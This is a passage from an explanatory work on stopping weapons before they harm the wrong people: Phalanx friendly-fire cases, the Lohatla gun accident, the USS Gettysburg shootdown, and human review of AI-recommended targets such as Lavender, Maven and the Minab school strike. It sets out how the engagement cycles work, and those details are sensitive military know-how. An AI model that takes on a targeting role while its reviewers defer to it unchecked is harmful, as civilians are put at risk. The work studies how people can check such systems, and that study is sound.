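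## When the order to stop fails or comes too late

The Patriot officers who spared the second F/A-18 had time to study its flight data because no missile had been launched yet. Once a weapon is firing or seconds from firing, a correct judgement helps only if the crew can stop the weapon in time. Crews have the least time with automatic ship guns.

### How Phalanx finds and fires at a target

Phalanx carries its own radars on the gun mount and can run a whole engagement without help from the rest of the ship. One radar searches the sky. For each object it detects, the computer checks whether the object is approaching, whether its speed is within set limits and whether its path could bring it into the ship. If the object meets all three criteria, a second radar locks on and the gun aims slightly ahead of it. In automatic mode, the gun opens fire as soon as the target is in range.

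The second radar then tracks both the target and the stream of bullets, and the computer shifts the aim to bring the two together. The gun fires until the target breaks up, turns away or otherwise stops meeting the criteria. The system then resumes searching and will attack the next object that meets the criteria.

The gun does not use IFF in this cycle, so a friendly jet flying towards the ship at the right speed looks much like a missile to it. The crew has to protect the jet in advance by switching on "hold fire" or by choosing a manual mode in which the gun tracks the target but does not fire until someone presses the trigger.

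Suppose, for illustration, that the gun detects an object at 5 km and opens fire at 1.5 km. A missile at 300 metres a second covers those 3.5 km in about 12 seconds and would hit the ship 5 seconds later. A jet at 175 metres a second takes 20 seconds, which is enough for an operator who already suspects a mistake to reach the switch. As in the earlier gun example, an operator who first has doubts when the gun opens fire will be too late.

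### Yuugiri, 1996

On 4 June 1996, an American A-6E attack jet was towing a practice target for the two Phalanx guns of the Japanese destroyer *Yuugiri* in the Pacific west of Hawaii. The jet was flying at 700 feet and 340 knots in clear weather. The ship's crew was supposed to identify the jet, then find the target behind it and fire at that. Instead, gunfire hit the jet mid-fuselage. Its engines caught fire and its hydraulics failed, but both airmen ejected and a boat from the *Yuugiri* picked them up within minutes.

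The War Zone reports that a mechanical failure in the gun was suspected at first. In October, Japan's investigation instead found that the gunnery officer had given the order to fire before the ship had made contact with the jet to confirm its position, and it faulted the captain for not noticing the mistake, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *HUMAN ERROR CITED IN DOWNING OF NAVY PLANE BY JAPANESE* (1996).

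How premature the order was depends on the length of the tow cable, and the two governments gave very different figures. American officials put the target about 2.5 miles behind the jet, which at 340 knots is a gap of about 23 seconds. A Japanese defence official said the cable was only 100 metres long, which would make the gap little more than half a second. With so short a cable, even a well-timed order would have been risky, because the jet and the target would have come into range almost together. Only a badly mistimed order could have endangered the jet if the cable was 2.5 miles long, so the finding against the gunnery officer is easier to accept if the American figure is right.

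The order also resembles the one that released the Patriot missile in 2003. If the gun was in automatic mode, permission to fire allowed it to attack whatever met the criteria first, and the jet was in front. The captain could have stopped the engagement only between the order and the first round. A rule requiring a second person to report the jet clear before anyone gave the order would have moved the check to a point when there was still time for it.

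Later versions of Phalanx have cameras that point where the gun points. Unlike the radar, they let the operator see the target before the gun fires, but this helps only if someone is watching the picture and has a hand near the switch.

### El Paso and Jarrett

In October 1989, during a routine gunnery exercise off the coast of Virginia and North Carolina, the Phalanx gun on the American cargo ship *El Paso* hit the amphibious assault ship *Iwo Jima*. The gunfire killed the *Iwo Jima*'s navigator, Lieutenant Commander Timothy Kirtley, and hit another sailor. In the usual account, the gun shot down its target drone, then fired at the drone again as it fell towards the sea, with the *Iwo Jima* beyond it.

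If that account is right, the gun had a legitimate target both times. A falling drone can still be close and moving fast, and the firing cycle does not account for a friendly ship in the background. Ships' guns have cut-outs that prevent them from firing into their own masts and decks, but these are fixed relative to the ship that carries the gun, so they cannot adjust for another vessel's movement. The crew could have protected the *Iwo Jima* by keeping her out of the line of fire or by switching to hold fire as soon as the drone was hit.

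The crew of the frigate *Jarrett* faced a harder choice on 25 February 1991, because the attack was real. An Iraqi anti-ship missile was heading for the battleship *Missouri* and its accompanying ships. The *Missouri* launched chaff, metal-coated strips that confuse a missile's radar. The *Jarrett*'s Phalanx, in automatic mode, is generally thought to have fired at the chaff. A few of its rounds struck the *Missouri*, two or three miles away, but killed nobody. A British destroyer shot down the missile.

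A crew could have prevented this with the hold-fire switch, but only by turning off the frigate's last defence while a missile was in the air. The calculation used to choose between approval and veto supports leaving the gun in automatic in that situation, since a missile hit could kill many sailors and stray rounds would probably kill few. The better remedy is to plan beforehand so that ships that may launch chaff are outside the field of fire of an automatic gun.

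### Lohatla, 2007

On 12 October 2007, a towed Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun with two 35 mm barrels killed nine South African soldiers during a live-fire exercise at Lohatla, an army training centre in the Northern Cape. Whether anyone could have stopped the gun depends on how long it fired, which accounts put at anywhere from a fraction of a second to about half a minute.

The next day, *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007) reported that a computerised gun had jammed, then fired uncontrollably, swinging through a full circle until its two 250-round magazines were empty. According to the article, an officer tried to shut the gun down but failed because a "computer gremlin" had taken over. It also quoted an army spokesman who assumed the problem was mechanical, so the software explanation was in doubt from the first day.

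The Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) reports that Defence Minister Mosiuoa Lekota gave parliament a very different account four days after the accident. He said eight guns stood 20 metres apart in a line, facing north towards targets up to 2 km away. The gun at the right-hand end stopped working, and technicians repaired it while the others went on firing. It then swung all the way to the left, and one barrel fired 15 to 20 shots along the line in an eighth of a second, hitting all the victims from the right.

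Those wounds fit a single swing and a short burst much better than a gun spinning in circles. But the minister's duration cannot be correct either, if the barrel fired at the 550 rounds a minute that Hosken and colleagues give:

| Account | Shots | Stated duration | Duration at 550 rounds a minute per barrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosken and colleagues, October 2007 | Up to 500, from two magazines | None | About 27 seconds |
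| The minister, October 2007 | 15 to 20, from one barrel | One-eighth of a second | 1.6 to 2.2 seconds |
| Engelbrecht, January 2008 | 8 | 2 seconds | About 0.9 seconds |

A barrel would need a rate of 7,200 rounds a minute to fire 15 shots in an eighth of a second. A shell travelling at more than 1,000 metres a second takes about that long to cross the 140 metres from the first gun to the last, so someone may have confused the two times, though that is a guess. The figures in *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) are easier to believe, especially if the two seconds include the swing.

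If soldiers had had 27 seconds, one of them might have reached a switch, and the deaths would have suggested that a control did not work. But in two seconds or less, a soldier would have had to see the gun turn, understand that it was out of control, reach it and act before the first few shells were fired. Nobody could be expected to do that, so the official accounts suggest that the deaths resulted from whatever allowed the barrels to swing rather than from a failed control.

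The army's board of inquiry found that a connection had broken between the traverse gearbox, which turns the gun from side to side, and the lever that selects the hand drive. The police also ruled out software and negligence. According to the minister, a pin had failed on a similar gun in another country and the manufacturer had not told South Africa. Army Technology, a trade publication, reports that an inspection found broken spring pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type. This defect rate considerably strengthens the mechanical explanation.

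The gun had software limits on where it could point, but they applied only in electric mode. On the day of the accident, all eight guns were in manual mode, in which the crew aims the gun and clamps it in position. With the clamped drive broken, nothing else kept the barrels pointing north. Better software would have made no difference, because software was not controlling the gun's movement.

Richard Young, the head of a defence technology company, told Engelbrecht that the available information suggested the gun's end-stops were not in place. An end-stop is a solid block that a gun cannot turn past. Young said the end-stops would also have disconnected the mounting's electrical and hydraulic systems. He was an outside expert working from partial information, and his view that someone must have been negligent contradicts the board's finding, but his point about the end-stops does not depend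 on who was to blame. The targets were to the north and the nearest crew was 90 degrees to the left, so there was ample room for a barrier between them.

Once the gun began to turn, only such a barrier could have saved the soldiers beside it, because it would have worked even if they had no warning or time to react. Earlier, the army could have unloaded the gun for the repair or moved the neighbouring crews away before anyone fired it again, but both measures depend on somebody expecting a repaired gun to swing sideways.

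### USS Gettysburg, 2024

In December 2024, the American cruiser *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at friendly jets. People on board, not a computer, ordered both launches. The redacted 152-page investigation that the Navy released a year later describes a crew that had lost track of friendly aircraft and a command that did not intervene.

The *Gettysburg* was in charge of air defence for the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* and its escorts in the Red Sea. On the evening of 21 December, the group attacked the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. The Houthis responded sooner than the *Gettysburg*'s crew expected. A U.S. official told The War Zone that American forces shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones that night (*F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*). Crews had good reason to expect more missiles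 and drones.

They knew much less about when their own jets would return. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and had taken no part in planning the strikes. Its watch team did not understand the plan for the aircraft's return. According to Air Force Times, observers on board believed every friendly aircraft had already landed. That belief was dangerous because it made a track's failure to answer IFF look like proof of an enemy.

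Several sources of information that could have corrected the crew were failing or unavailable:

- **IFF** had been failing intermittently for weeks, sometimes showing old replies or missing the encrypted Mode 5 ones.
- **Link 16**, the data link through which friendly aircraft report who and where they are, had gone down from about 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. (all times here are GMT, three hours behind local time).
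- **The cruiser's main radar** was running with reduced coverage while a helicopter landed, until shortly before the shots.
- **The radar aircraft** overhead had trouble with its own radar.

As the jets approached, the shift was changing in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew directs the ship's weapons. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the incoming operators did not know the identification friend or foe (IFF) system was malfunctioning. They saw two returning jets as "unknown" and took them for cruise missiles.

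The label "unknown" fairly described what the system had on the jets, whereas in the Patriot shootdowns the display showed a missile. The Aviationist's statement that no mechanical failures contributed is hard to reconcile with its own list of malfunctions. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the investigation counted the deficient IFF and Link 16 among the circumstances of the shootdown.

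#### Two shots in about a minute

The *Gettysburg* fired both missiles between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. The crew of the first jet watched the launch and assumed the target was a drone. When the missile changed course towards them, they ejected, and the missile destroyed the aircraft.

The second crew saw the explosion, then a second missile turning towards them. The pilot switched on the afterburners and asked for one more second before ejecting. The missile's motor burned out, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them, or about 100 feet according to the Navy. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

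The second missile more likely missed because of luck and the pilot's acceleration than because somebody on the ship stopped it. The aircrew said that it ran out of fuel, passed close enough to shake the aircraft and then fell into the sea. The Washington Times writes that it "deactivated before impact", which could suggest an intervention, but no account attributes the miss to an order from the ship.

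The strike group's staff had their first sign of trouble at 11:25, when the group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what had been labelled a missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who monitored the fight for the admiral, gave no order to stop for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement.

The five-minute delay did not cause either shot, because the second missile was launched within about a minute of the first. To protect the second jet, the staff would have had to understand the lawyer's observation or the radio call and get an order to the cruiser within that minute. The remaining four minutes mattered because the *Gettysburg* was still free to fire, with a third jet already targeted. Luck or restraint aboard the cruiser prevented further harm.

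#### Break engage, hold fire and cease fire

The investigation lists three orders that the battle watch captain could have given. They sound interchangeable, but in American air-defence usage they have different consequences for a missile that is already flying:

| Order | What it stops | Missile already in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Break engage | The attack on one track | The crew breaks off the attack if the weapon allows it |
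| Hold fire | All firing, as an emergency measure | The crew must prevent an interception if technically possible |
| Cease fire | New shots, while tracking continues | May continue to its target |

The last two meanings are well established in American doctrine. Public sources define "break engage" less clearly, so the first row is an interpretation of how the Navy uses it.

A cease-fire order just after the second launch could therefore have left the missile on course for the jet, even if the crew had obeyed it perfectly. The right order for a missile in the air was "hold fire". It might have worked because most versions of the SM-2 missile need the ship's radar to illuminate the target during the final approach, so cutting the beam should normally make the missile miss. Since using the wrong phrase in an emergency could mean losing an aircraft, crews could run drills in which a missile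 is already in flight and check which phrase people use.

#### Who could have objected

The investigation found that the admiral commanding the group also had the authority to stop the second shot and should have done so, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. Under what the Navy calls command by negation, a subordinate, here the captain of the *Gettysburg*, acts on his own authority, and the admiral or the battle watch captain steps in only to forbid an action.

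Command by negation works like veto mode, with people in place of the machine. Nothing aboard the cruiser would fire until a person approved it, but the engagement would go ahead unless the next level of command objected. A watch officer at that level who was confused or waiting for confirmation had the same effect on the engagement as one who agreed with it. Unlike a Patriot operator in veto mode, he had no countdown on a screen to prompt him.

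The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), names a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser" as a contributing cause. Forceful backup means speaking up when a colleague or superior is making a mistake, and persisting until they respond. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that investigators found failures at every level to spot warning signs or voice concerns, and too much reliance on the ship's technology. The investigators judged the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", but also concluded that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent it.

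The War Zone reports that calls to cease fire went ignored or unheard. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who had commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave more detail in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, months before the Navy's report came out. One operator on the *Gettysburg* had received a valid Mode 5 reply from the jet before the radar coverage was reduced. When the radar found the jet again, an operator labelled it an incoming missile. Another operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions and pressed a button to report this, but the report got stuck in the computer. A woman on the carrier said over the air-defence radio that the jet was friendly, but she did not repeat it forcefully enough for anyone to act on it.

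Eyer relied on unnamed sources, so these details are less certain than the Navy's findings. The investigation later confirmed much of his outline, including the IFF faults, the Link 16 problems and the reduced radar coverage, which makes the rest somewhat more credible. His own account contradicts his conclusion that the faults made the engagement "inevitable". In it, at least three people had the right answer at some point, and any of them might have prevented the shot by insisting on it.

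Eyer also writes that the ship automatically sends an IFF query before any missile launch and cannot fire at a target that gives a valid Mode 5 reply. This safeguard cannot block a launch if the reply never reaches the weapon system, even if the aircraft sent one. A similar safeguard in Patriot failed to protect the Tornado for a similar reason. When the IFF is unreliable, the crew loses both its best evidence and its last automatic stop.

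### What a working stop would have needed

A stop button at the operator's console would have been little use in most of these incidents. The safeguard that might have worked, and the last moment at which it could have helped, varied a great deal:

| Incident | What could have stopped it | When it had to be in place |
|---|---|---|
| Lohatla | A solid stop on the gun's traverse | Before anyone fired the repaired gun |
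| *El Paso* | A hold-fire switch within reach, or a clear background | Before the gun attacked the falling drone |
| *Jarrett* | A hold-fire switch, at the price of the ship's last defence | Before the chaff came within the gun's criteria |
| *Yuugiri* | A second person confirming that the jet was clear | Before the order to fire |
| *Gettysburg*, first jet | Someone insisting that the jet was friendly | Before launch |
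| *Gettysburg*, second jet | An order to hold fire that the ship heard and obeyed | Within about a minute of the first launch |

Physical barriers are the most dependable safeguard because they don't rely on anyone noticing a problem. They suit a gun on a range, where the safe directions are known in advance. They are nearly useless for protecting friendly aircraft that may approach from anywhere, because a ship that blocked its guns from firing in all those directions could not defend itself.

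A stop switch can protect moving friendly forces, but its value depends on where it is and who may use it. If the operator has to ask permission, that takes up some of the time left to stop the gun. An evaluator can measure the delay by having a colleague declare a mistake without warning and timing how long it takes before the gun can no longer fire. The test should include a broken component, because the switch won't work if it depends on the part that has failed.

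The Navy's code word for possible friendly fire, "bittersweet", is easier to pick out over noise than a sentence about a particular track. It still has to reach the person at the firing controls, who has to know what to do on hearing it. If the strike group had rehearsed it together more often, the battle watch captain might have had a ready response to the lawyer's observation. The group had planned ten days of training together at sea but got only two.

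An objection is the hardest of these to design for, because a captain can hear it and proceed anyway, as the captain of the *Vincennes* did when an officer suggested that the aircraft might be an airliner. A stronger rule would require the launch to pause until somebody had checked any specific objection, such as "that track answered IFF".

When the missiles are real, such a rule can reduce the crew's chances to intercept them. In the earlier missile example, the crew could pause for up to about 7 seconds without losing an attempt at the target, so a captain could reasonably allow any sailor to impose a pause that short, even under attack. If the check takes longer, the captain has to decide whether the objection justifies giving up an interception attempt.

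## Checking targets recommended by AI software

A ship's captain under missile attack may have 7 seconds to object, while officers planning a strike on a building often have hours or days because the building does not move. Armed forces now use software that searches satellite images, intercepted communications and old intelligence files, then recommends people, buildings or vehicles to attack. A person approves or rejects each proposal, much as in approval mode. The main limit on this check is the number of proposals, because more proposals leave less time to check each one.

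Evidence of a mistake is also harder to find. An operator's console shows when an airliner is climbing, but an intelligence file that lists a school as a barracks looks normal until somebody compares it with a recent photograph. The override window can therefore last for years and close without anyone having checked the entry.

### How long a proper check takes

An AI-assisted targeting unit could realistically propose 100 targets a day. Aviv Kochavi, who commanded the Israeli military until January 2023, told the news site Ynet in 2023 that one such unit had produced that many during the 2021 fighting in Gaza. He said the military had previously produced about 50 a year.

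A person who spends 20 seconds checking each of 100 recommended targets will finish in about 33 minutes. Spending 30 minutes on each would take 50 hours, which is more than six people can do in an eight-hour day.

| Proposals a day | 20 seconds each | 5 minutes each | 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33 minutes | 8.3 hours | 50 hours |
| 1,000 | 5.6 hours | 83 hours | 500 hours |

Software suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

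The same software lets armed forces do this work with far fewer people. The Maven Smart System is the main American program for finding targets and planning strikes. Using it, 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*). If each of those 20 people spent a 12-hour shift only reviewing proposals, they could give each of 1,000 proposals about 14 minutes. In practice they would have less time, because they would also have to choose weapons and plan the strikes.

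More proposals also mean more mistakes, even if the software is no less accurate. Suppose 5% of proposals are wrong and careful reviewers catch four out of five of the wrong ones. If there are 100 proposals a day, one wrong target will get through each day, and if there are 1,000, ten will. If the reviewers have to rush the longer list and catch only two out of five, 30 will get through. Lawfare similarly argues that AI magnifies old sources of error by increasing the number of targets each operator can attack.

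Reviewers can save time by checking some proposals more thoroughly than others. Spending an hour on each of the 20 riskiest and 5 minutes on each of the other 80 takes about 27 hours instead of 50. But reviewers should not use the software's confidence to pick the 20, since the worst mistakes may be the ones it rates as certain. The age of the latest photograph, or a school or clinic nearby, would be a better guide.

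### What the experiments found

One early experiment concerned the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that operators can redirect in flight. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain asked 64 engineering students to choose which missile to send to a newly discovered target. Each student chose once from a printed table of available missiles and once from a table that also ranked the computer's three best options. For half the students, the briefing included intelligence that the computer could not take into account, which made its recommendation wrong.

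The ranking made the students significantly faster but not significantly more accurate overall. They gave more wrong answers when the computer was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.024). They also took no longer when it was wrong, so many may not have noticed the conflict with their briefing. With only one decision per table, the experiment could not show whether they would have learned to be more careful.

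Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) compared aids that only organised information with aids that recommended an action, in a simulated battle where participants matched friendly units to enemy ones. When the aid was right 80% of the time, its mistakes did more harm if it recommended an action than if it only organised the information. When it was right 60% of the time, mistakes reduced accuracy with both kinds of aid.

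In *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias* (2012), Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues gave 100 people the same task, with 10 seconds for each decision. Participants chose correctly about 83% of the time without help, 94% with an aid that was always right, and 89% with one that was right 80% of the time. Even the imperfect aid seemed to help, although everyone did the unaided trials first and may have improved with practice.

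Participants were probably much less accurate than that average when the advice was wrong. If they were right in 94% of the trials with good advice, as they were with the perfect aid, then an overall average of 89% means they were right in only about two-thirds of the trials with bad advice, well below their unaided score. An aid can thus improve overall accuracy while making people worse at catching its errors, which is what they are there to do.

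#### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether its source was described as extensively tested.

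Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Automation bias was greatest among those who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew most. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their own competence. The results for the most knowledgeable participants are weak evidence about real experts, because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

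Kahn and her co-authors repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. These percentages count all trials with AI advice, good or bad. For only the trials with bad advice, the researchers' statistical model gives about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians.

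The difference is encouraging, but military training may not be the reason for it. People were not assigned to West Point at random, and the civilians took part in 2022, before chatbots became common. The civilians were also much worse at the task. They were right 52% of the time in the practice rounds, hardly better than guessing between two answers, so they had good reason to take advice. The cadets were right 77% of the time. The difference remained when Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

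The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make excessive distrust a much bigger problem than excessive trust. This figure is probably far too high. The cadets had 516 easier trials with AI advice, and about half of that advice should have been correct. The researchers count 229 rejections, which would mean the cadets rejected nearly nine out of ten pieces of correct advice. The researchers most likely counted it as a rejection when a cadet already had the right answer and so had nothing to change. A commander should not use this result to argue that reviewers need to trust AI more.

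The paper cites the *Vincennes* as a real case of such distrust, saying that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and the crew rejected that identification. The Navy's investigation does not support this account, because Aegis could not determine the type of aircraft and so gave the crew no identification to reject.

Studies of students and online volunteers may also overstate how often professionals accept bad advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Those four all used experts doing tasks from their own work, and the studies that found bias under those conditions found much weaker evidence of it. The survey suggests that many other participants had no incentive to check the advice. But a military reviewer with a long list of targets and a deadline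 may not have much incentive either, so expertise alone is not a safeguard.

### Which remedies work

**Training** has the least direct evidence, because none of these studies assigned it at random. The West Point result is compatible with a benefit. The nine-country result suggests that a brief introduction to AI could make things worse if it takes people from knowing nothing to knowing a little. The content of training also matters, since Patriot crews trained for years and learned to trust their system too much.

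Cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of trials when the source had supposedly undergone extensive testing and in 4.6% when its testing was unfinished. Civilians made almost no distinction. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust. It would be sensible in real life, but in the experiment the "tested" source was no more accurate than the other. An officer who learns to rely on reports of testing could therefore be misled by an exaggerated report.

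Explanations of an AI system's advice can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI, according to research that Kahn and colleagues cite. The most effective designs encourage users to verify the advice. When the software recommends a building as a target, a dated photograph and a link to the original intelligence report are probably more useful than a sentence about why the software gave the building a high score.

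People who can check a recommendation may not do so. Participants in the 2012 battle simulation could press a button to see the distances behind each recommendation. Parasuraman and colleagues had grouped them by variants of a gene that affects brain chemistry, and the group that pressed the button more often also made fewer mistakes when the advice was wrong. The genetic explanation is uncertain because many findings of this type have failed to replicate. The link between checking and accuracy is more plausible, but the experiment did not test whether making everyone check would improve accuracy.

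A study outside the military provides a better test of **an independent first judgement** and **a forced delay**. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) gave 199 online participants AI advice on replacing ingredients in meals. Some had to decide before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and others had to ask for it. Taken together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but participants liked them less. Horowitz and Kahn could not test whether judging first helps, because all their participants did so.

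Both remedies take time. A 30-second delay on each of 100 proposals adds 50 minutes a day and gives the reviewer no new evidence. To judge independently, the reviewer has to examine the building without seeing the software's conclusion, which could take most of the 30 minutes in the earlier calculation. Commanders could require this for a random sample of proposals and for the riskiest ones. The random sample would also let them estimate how often the software is wrong.

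Cummings and Guerlain chose to remove the recommendation from the Tomahawk display. The computer would list every missile able to reach the target, and the operator would choose without a ranking. This is harder when software finds the targets, because listing a target already recommends it. Designers could still hide the software's score until the reviewer has looked at the evidence.

CSET recommends combining training, design and better procedures, but bases this advice on case studies rather than on tests of each remedy. None of the experiments described here measured how people review hundreds of real targets over weeks of war.

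### Israeli systems in Gaza

Since 2023, journalists have described two Israeli programs. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender helps to identify people as suspected militants. The Israeli military has confirmed that it uses Gospel, which it described in November 2023 as a way to produce targets quickly. It said that an analyst makes a separate identification, which should match the software's recommendation.

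The best-known account of human review comes from six Israeli intelligence officers, who spoke anonymously to Yuval Abraham for an April 2024 article in +972 Magazine, an Israeli and Palestinian publication. They said that Lavender, an AI system, had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war in Gaza, and that the military used it knowing that about 10% of its identifications were wrong. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that the person was a man.

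If this is accurate, the check could catch only one kind of mistake. It would reveal that a woman was using a phone linked to a suspect, but not that the software had mistaken a male civilian for a fighter.

The military denied the central claims. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and that the military did not use AI to predict whether someone was a terrorist. It also said that its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Such rules are evidence of what analysts were supposed to do, but not of how long they spent examining each target.

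Kahn and colleagues write in a footnote that the reports of reviews lasting only seconds were "likely incorrect". Citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, they say that the use of Lavender instead reflected the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept. Both explanations could be true, since commanders could have accepted weak evidence while reviewers spent little time on it.

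Reviewing 37,000 people at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours. At 30 minutes each, it would take 18,500 hours, which 100 analysts could finish in about 23 eight-hour days. A longer review was possible in principle, though it would have delayed attacks and taken analysts away from other work. No public inquiry has established how long the reviews lasted, or how many strikes began with a recommendation from either program.

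### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had struck it with two cruise missiles, killing 157 people, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Other death counts are higher, up to about 180.

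The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside its perimeter. An Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, cited by Air Force Times, found that the wall separating them was built between 2013 and 2016. The school also had its own website. Public evidence of the mistake had therefore been available for about a decade before the attack.

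#### What officials and named people have said

American officials have confirmed that the military used AI in the campaign, but not what it did in this strike. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said Maven helped identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them. When The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) asked whether AI had a role in the school strike, Central Command, which ran the campaign, declined to comment because of the investigation.

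That investigation began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress were still demanding the results in July. The Pentagon had not published them by 23 October.

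David Petraeus, a retired general, said that day that he believed AI had helped with the targeting but a person had made the decision. EconoTimes presents this as his own assessment. His account is plausible, since Maven is designed to inform human decisions, but it does not show how carefully that person checked the recommendation.

#### What anonymous sources have said

Most of the detail comes from people whom reporters did not name. Several accounts agree that the error began with old data. Just Security summarises reports that a preliminary military inquiry blamed outdated target coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service. The accounts differ on why nobody corrected it:

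- **Nobody saw the correction.** The Los Angeles Times, as The Decoder recounts, reported that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier. Others missed the analyst's note, and the databases did not exchange information.
- **Staff ignored warnings.** Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development software contained alerts to check old intelligence again, but that staff disregarded them for the sake of speed, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.
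- **Staff trusted Maven too much.** Bloomberg's sources, quoted by EconoTimes, said that Maven had recommended the site and that some Central Command personnel had too much confidence in its recommendations. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts.

Only the Bloomberg account describes automation bias. If CNN's sources are right, the software gave a useful warning and people overrode it, which is almost the opposite. The Los Angeles Times account suggests that a careful reviewer might still have approved the strike, because the correction was stored elsewhere. All three accounts could be partly true. A general alert about old data could have appeared on screen while the analyst's specific correction remained in another database.

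The evidence allows for both people and software to share the blame for the strike, although the headline of Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blames only people. People entered the target's record and failed to update it, but software may have put it in front of a decision-maker faster and with more apparent authority. Semafor notes that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new satellite photos. It also reports that Maven can reduce hours or days of planning to minutes. Reviewers would have had enough time to compare the photos if they had used the time saved to do so.

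Reviewers were probably under heavy pressure. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* cites a Washington Post report that officials had added hundreds of locations to potential target lists in the weeks before the attack. It is not clear whether the school was one of these additions or had been on a list for years.

The role of Anthropic's Claude is also uncertain. The Decoder says Claude is part of Maven and credits it with the roughly 1,000 suggestions on the first day. The New York Times (2026) says that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. It also reports that investigators examined whether AI or other data-processing programs were to blame. No published inquiry has established whether Claude or Maven selected the school, or whether staff using the same outdated record would have selected it without them.

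#### More software as a check

By September, Central Command had tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026). Software could help a great deal, because people are slow at comparing thousands of old files with new images. But the checking software has to use different evidence from the program that proposed the target, because two programs that use the same outdated entry will agree with each other, as the Patriot units did in 2003.

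In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found that civilian harm in Somalia increased when the military introduced the AI targeting software Maven, and found no evidence that the software reduced harm. The timing does not prove that Maven caused the increase, since the pace of strikes and the rules for approving them can also change. To separate these causes, investigators would need to know which targets the software proposed, what evidence each reviewer opened, and how long they spent on it.

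## Investigating an incident

How much investigators can learn depends heavily on what the equipment recorded and on what people did in the first few hours. Accounts of the Minab strike disagree about what the reviewers saw, and a log of the files each of them opened could resolve much of the disagreement. The F/A-18 shootdown of 2003 also remains in dispute because the Patriot battalion's data recorders reportedly were not working. The Defense Science Board complained that for the friendly-fire incidents of that war there was often "insufficient data to pin down the exact causes of failure".

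### From the first report to the last

The first job is to stop the weapon from repeating the mistake. A commander can order it to hold fire, change its mode or give its sector to a neighbouring unit, and should warn every other unit with the same equipment. The F/A-18 was shot down only ten days after the Tornado.

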